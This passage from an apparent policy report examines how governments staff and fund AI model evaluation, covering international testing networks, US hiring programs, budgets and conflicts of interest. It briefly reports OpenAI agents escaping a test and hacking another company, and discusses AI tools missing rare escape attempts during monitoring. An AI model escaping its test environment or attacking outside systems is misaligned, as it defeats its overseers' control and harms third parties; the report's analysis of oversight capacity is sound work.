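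Singapore and South Korea followed up with a smaller test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as welcoming a new employee or booking a flight. None completed every task both correctly and safely. This time the researchers scored correctness separately from safety and recorded when an agent had failed too early to face the risk, which resolved much of the earlier confusion between unsafe agents and incompetent ones.

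The institutes each built their own version of the test to see whether the setup affected the findings. Only eight people wrote the report, four from each institute, and they say they contributed equally.

### Whether small institutes can rely on larger ones

Governments could avoid a lot of duplicate work if the larger institutes tested frontier models and shared the results. Sharing methods already works fairly well. In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, published its first best-practice guide, which explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests and get a model to perform at its best (NAAIMES, 2026). France's institute added that evaluators with few resources should first identify which decision the results could change, then start with a cheap test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes both.

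Joint tests can also help a small institute learn to run tests itself. In the second exercise (February 2025), the South Korean institute translated and scored answers but has no recorded role in running models. It ran variations in the third exercise, then built a full test environment for the project with Singapore. Japan, however, ran its own tests in the second exercise but has no recorded model runs in the third, and Canada has no recorded runs in any of the three.

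In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part doesn't make an institute independent if another body controls the models, computers and scoring. Their warning is fair, but their evidence can't show whether Canada wanted to run models and couldn't, or was happy to let others do it. The published reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than the other participants' work.

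Access to unreleased models is harder to share. The first exercise and the language part of the second used open-weight models, which avoided the problem. Companies give early access to particular institutes, and the US government can influence which ones. According to media reports in 2026, the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with the British institute until American authorities had assessed them. In October the British AI minister said that Britain would keep its early access after working with the US government, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. A smaller country that relied on British test results would therefore depend on the US government as well as the British government.

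Japan has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Anthropic agreement lists the main terms as exchanging information, developing tests and discussing future technology. Access to unreleased models isn't among them, although the Cabinet Office wants Japan's AI institute to evaluate new products from companies that have signed agreements.

An institute that has tested a model may be unable to share everything it found. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's ISED, favors openness about methods but advises evaluators to withhold details that could help someone make a weapon, hack a network or get around a model's safeguards. Governments could exchange those details in secret, but the recipient would need staff with security clearances who understood them. Without the details, a small institute can read that a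 model is dangerous but can't check the finding or test whether its own country's defenses would work.

The members also want different things from the network. In February 2026 CAISI (2026) promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. In *JAI-Trust*, Murakami (2026) says her institute aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In 2025 China proposed a separate international AI organization headquartered in Shanghai. Even friendly governments may not test what a partner most needs. Kenya had to write its own tasks on local kinds of fraud, and the network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member.

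A small institute can therefore borrow methods and software, and can often use a larger institute's published findings on a model's general abilities. It still needs people who can test models in local languages and judge what the findings mean for its country's banks, hospitals and power grid. Japan's ruling party wants J-AISI to do more, and has asked the government to turn it into a body that developers around the world ask to test frontier models before release. J-AISI would do this with help from other Japanese laboratories at first, and eventually with its own staff.

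## Proposals for adding expert staff quickly

The US government pays AI experts far less than companies do and takes months to hire them. In 2025 and 2026, officials and outside groups launched several programs to bring in experts faster. The largest, Tech Force, had put about 500 people to work by late 2026, but judging by its description of the jobs, most were modernizing government computer systems.

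### What holds hiring back

In 2025 the pay scale for most federal employees topped out at $195,200, while the median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000. Both figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank. Agencies can add an annual bonus of up to 25% of salary, or up to 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but total pay normally can't exceed $250,600. With a 25% bonus, an employee on the top salary would earn $244,000, still less than half the industry median. Pay can't be the whole problem, because Britain's institute has recruited over 100 technical staff at similar or lower rates.

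Hiring is also slow. The Institute for Law & AI found in November 2025 that even the government's expedited methods routinely take three to six months. If an agency had started such a hire on April 17, 2026, the day the White House chief of staff met Anthropic's chief executive about Mythos, the new expert would have arrived between mid-July and mid-October. By then President Trump had signed his executive order, and the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models.

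The study examined three legal routes for bringing in outsiders, each with a different drawback:

- **The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)** lets an agency borrow someone from a university or nonprofit and share the cost. It excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** are open to company employees, but the appointee can't do work that the agency's regular employees already do. A consultant could advise a testing team but might not be allowed to join it.
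- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work, but the employer can't share the cost, so the expert may have to take a large pay cut.

Many jobs also require a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest common level can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get the clearances that much crisis work requires, which rules out many of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use can disqualify others. Agencies can let people start work on interim clearances while the full check continues, but they do this unevenly, according to *US Tech Force*, a separate analysis from early 2026 by the Institute for Law & AI. Some political appointees have received clearances within days, so a faster process is possible when senior officials insist on it.

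Share ownership is a harder problem because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or options that they receive over several years. If an OpenAI engineer helped the government test Anthropic's newest model, a bad result could make the engineer's own shares more valuable. Conflict-of-interest rules may require the engineer to sell the shares or stay out of decisions that could affect their value. Someone taking a two-year job might accept that, but few people would give up their shares to help for three weeks. Some restrictions also continue after the person leaves government.

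Even with all these rules relaxed, hiring managers would still often lack the knowledge to tell a strong AI applicant from a weak one, and several agencies might pursue the same candidate without knowing it. A bipartisan bill introduced in December 2025 would help federal hiring teams assess AI applicants.

### Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025 with a goal of 1,000 fellows a year, mostly early in their careers, serving for one to two years. About 30 companies agreed to support the program and can nominate their own employees. The program's managers were expected to come mostly from these companies.

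In May 2026 OPM had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is half the goal for the first group. An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and another official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. OPM said it would reach its goal.

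Tech Force missed its target but is still larger than comparable efforts. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 in its 2024 group. Tech Force's own list of projects covers AI adoption, software development, data and online services. It doesn't include testing frontier models, though fellows could be assigned to that work. Nobody has published how many of the 500 work on frontier AI policy, so adding them to an estimate of frontier staff would be a mistake.

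Agencies also have to pay the fellows. AFPI wants Congress to provide $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of each salary. For 1,000 fellows, that is $50,000 each, which implies salaries of about $150,000.

OPM is adding recruiting tracks for particular departments, including one to recruit software engineers for the Pentagon, according to its *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. In Congress, a House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Without one, an agency could spend months hiring and clearing someone, then lose them just as they had learned the job.

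### A reserve for emergencies

In the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, the White House told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to start building an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, but it set no size, pay or length of service. OPM only had to "initiate efforts" by October 3, so it could meet the deadline without recruiting anyone.

On December 1, OPM accidentally published a draft recruitment website for a reserve of technology workers, then quickly took it down. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) describes screenshots obtained by The Washington Sun. Members would keep their regular jobs and advise the Pentagon in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with security clearances, and would probably become special government employees, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days of work a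 year. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules. The reserve appears to have been at the recruitment stage six months after Trump ordered it.

Officials said volunteers would never advise on matters involving their own employers. This rule is sensible, but it would exclude the people who know a model best. If an Anthropic model caused the emergency, Anthropic's staff could not advise as reservists, and most other people with comparable experience would work for its competitors. University researchers would have fewer conflicts of interest but might never have worked on a model that large.

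The reserve would also add little labor for its size. If 100 members each served ten days a year, they would provide 1,000 working days, or about four full-time employees. Its value would come from having many specialists available in the same week, which would require OPM to check and train them beforehand. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and warned of problems with clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay.

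The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a more complete version, in which reservists would already have clearances, train together regularly, and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Job protection matters because an AI company may need its security experts most during the same crisis for which the government calls them up, and could refuse to release them. AFPI suggested spending $100 million on a Pentagon reserve, including pay and clearances.

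### Fellowships and loans

In June 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced technical and policy people into federal offices. It wanted placements to begin as soon as possible but did not announce how many there would be. Horizon chooses candidates who already know AI or security, so even ten fellows could noticeably help offices that have only a few AI staff.

Universities and nonprofits also lend people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. For example, Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University joined the Biden White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). There is no overall target for such loans.

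| Scheme | Places announced | People at work | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Force | 1,000 a year | About 500 in November 2026 | One to two years |
| Strategic Reserve | No size set | None announced | On call, probably up to 130 days a year |
| Horizon's rapid response fellowship | No number in the launch announcement | No number in the launch announcement | Not given in the launch announcement |
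| University and nonprofit loans | No overall target | No published total | Temporary, agreed case by case |

### Plans for a larger testing center

Other proposals would add permanent staff to the government's model-testing center. AFPI estimated in March 2026 that the center had 20 to 30 full-time employees, and the center's budget suggests about 30.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) designed two larger versions. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million and carry out all of the center's AI Action Plan tasks related to preparing for advanced AI. It would test more models more often, help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and do more work on international standards.

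IFP reached the larger figure by pricing the work task by task:

| Work | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building tests and writing standards | $24.6 million |
| Following AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| **Subtotal** | **$52 million** |

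The rest pays for managers and support staff, outside contracts, computing and other overhead. IFP consulted leading evaluation organizations and compared its proposed staffing with that of similar bodies, including the British institute. It assumes that most tests will last for years, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. That may be too optimistic, because models have improved quickly at hacking tests, and a test that every model passes is of little use. If the center has to replace its tests often, even $84 million may be too little.

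AFPI recommends $50 million to $100 million a year, arguing that the center has more missions than people and that other countries spend more on theirs. Its comparison uses total commitments, which cover different periods in different countries, so it is a poor guide to annual budgets. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, but the cost of testing a model doesn't rise with the wealth of the country testing it.

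Egan and colleagues' sample budget for the Center for a New American Security assumes nearly the same cost per technical employee as IFP's, but leaves a larger share for non-staff expenses. The table applies both groups' cost assumptions to the proposed budgets. The results are estimates, not the groups' own staffing targets.

| Annual budget | Proposed by | Staff on IFP's assumptions | Staff on Egan and colleagues' assumptions |
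|---|---|---|---|
| $26 million | IFP, limited version | 57 | 43 |
| $27 million | Administration, for fiscal 2027 | 59 | 45 |
| $50 million | AFPI, low end | 110 | 83 |
| $84 million | IFP, equipped version | 185 | 140 |
| $100 million | AFPI, high end | 220 | 167 |

The administration's request would therefore pay for roughly 45 to 60 people. The administration drew it up before Anthropic released Mythos, and IFP considers it too small for what followed. House members have also asked for more money, but the center still wasn't hiring at the end of September, just before fiscal 2027 began.

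Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, the center's parent agency. IFP supports the bill but says its passage is uncertain. The administration could also increase the center's funding without new legislation. NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, and IFP says leaders can redirect roughly 70% of it. Raising the center's budget from about $15 million now to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

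Funding alone wouldn't get the American center to 185 employees quickly. Britain's technical team took about three years to grow from 14 people to 100. At that pace, the center would need more than five years to grow from 30 people to 185. AFPI therefore also wants the center to get first choice of Tech Force fellows and Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules.

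### Whose interests outside experts serve

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about AI fellows on loan from outside organizations. He said there were reasonable concerns that the fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders." Buchanan's case shows why critics worry. His research center at Georgetown got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. In government, Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them.

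Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The documents connect Buchanan to an Anthropic investor, but they don't show that the investor influenced his advice. An official without that connection could also have supported the chip limits to slow China's military.

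Cruz's concern applies at least as strongly to people who come from AI companies. Tech Force's partners include OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Employees they nominate must take unpaid leave or resign, but the program expects they can keep shares they have earned but not yet received. Those shares are a more direct financial interest than a university grant from a foundation whose donor owns part of a company. The EPIC Act's foundation could create a similar conflict if AI developers helped pay for the office that tests their models.

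Agencies could publish who pays each outside expert and keep the expert out of decisions that affect the funder. This works well for a test of one model but is harder for broad policies, such as those on chip exports, which affect nearly every AI company.

### Staff who leave for AI companies

Officials who hope to work for an AI company may hesitate to upset it, and those who leave to join one take their knowledge of the government's methods with them. Dean Ball went from the White House to a think tank and then to OpenAI within about a year. Tech Force almost encourages such moves, because its partner companies promise to consider former fellows for jobs.

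But a strict ban on moving to industry would make hiring harder, because many experts would not join the government if they couldn't go back. Hiring from industry also brings knowledge into government. Collin Burns's time at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, was useful experience for running the testing center, though the White House quickly removed him. A rule that disqualified anyone who had worked at an AI company would leave few candidates with experience of frontier models.

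The government could instead make it easier for experts to stay or return. The Institute for Law & AI suggests giving fellows up to three years after their terms end to apply for permanent jobs without competing against the general public. It also suggests sending some career officials to work at companies for a year or two. They would return with current technical knowledge, but perhaps also with more sympathy for the companies.

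### Whether a bigger office would overreach

AFPI wants a larger testing center but fears what a later administration might do with it. It cites a 2024 attempt, by presidential memorandum, to have the center run voluntary tests for discrimination and bias, though AFPI says the center never worked on diversity programs. It wants Congress to define the center's mission in law and forbid such work. A mission set in law would also protect the center from sudden changes under the present administration, which paused the center's public reports in June. But a broad ban could discourage staff from checking whether a model gives some patients worse medical advice than others.

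Opponents of regulation worry instead that an office with 185 staff might look for more things to test, and that voluntary tests could become a condition of release. But hiring more people wouldn't give the testing center the legal power to block a model, while the commerce secretary needed only a letter to make Anthropic turn off two models in June. Congress could limit overreach by restricting when officials may stop a release, while still paying for enough testers to inform that decision.

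### Work that others could take over

Private evaluators already do some of the government's work, as Scale AI did when it built a chemistry test with the center. The government could go further and accredit evaluators after checking their methods, security and independence, and then accept their results. IFP says industry is already good at measuring models' general abilities, so IFP proposes few government staff for that work. Outside researchers could also do much of the work on hidden backdoors. Agencies could pay evaluators a retainer to be available in a crisis, but would need to sign the contracts in advance.

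An evaluator that depends on developers for business may be reluctant to fail their models. The government could reduce that reluctance by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the developer. The government would still need technical staff to repeat some tests and notice poor work. AFPI argues that only the government can comprehensively assess national security dangers and foreign models. That is right for work that uses secret intelligence, but too strong for foreign models in general, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models.

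Companies could also regulate themselves through an industry body, an idea the White House's AI task force was considering in the autumn. Developers employ hundreds of safety and security researchers and know their own models better than any official. They could write technical standards, test models during development and warn each other about attacks. But large teams don't guarantee control, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test and hacked another company. An industry body would struggle to punish one of its biggest members, or to order a delay that would cost all its members money.

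AI tools could let a small team do more. Models can write test code, run thousands of attempts and sort the records for people to read. Ball used them to prepare for objections from agencies while drafting the Action Plan. Models' judgment is less dependable. In the international test of AI agents in 2025, automated judges were usually more lenient than human reviewers.

*The numbers in this example are invented.* A team has 1,000 test records, and each takes ten minutes to read, so reading them all would take 167 hours. An AI tool picks out 200 that look dangerous, and staff read those plus a random 80 of the other 800, which takes 47 hours. If the tool misses 20% of dangerous records and 50 exist, the team will find about 41, enough to show that the model can do harm. If only one exists, the team has an 18% chance of missing it. The tool is therefore good for measuring common failures but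 risky to rely on for finding rare ones, such as an attempt to escape from a test.

| Alternative | Work it could take over | What a public official still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited evaluators | General ability tests, repeat tests after a fix, research on backdoors | Whether the evaluator is independent and the result justifies action |
| Industry body | Technical standards, testing during development, warnings about attacks | Whether the standards protect the public, and what to do if a company breaks them |
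| AI tools | Running tests, sorting records, preparing drafts | Whether the tool missed something important, and what the findings mean for policy |

In an example from IFP, policymakers will have to decide how capable a freely downloadable model can become before its biological risks are unacceptable. Evaluators can measure how much the model helps a novice, and intelligence analysts can estimate who would misuse it. But deciding how much risk to accept in return for cheaper research and new medicines is a political choice, and it needs an official who understands the evidence and whom the public can hold responsible.
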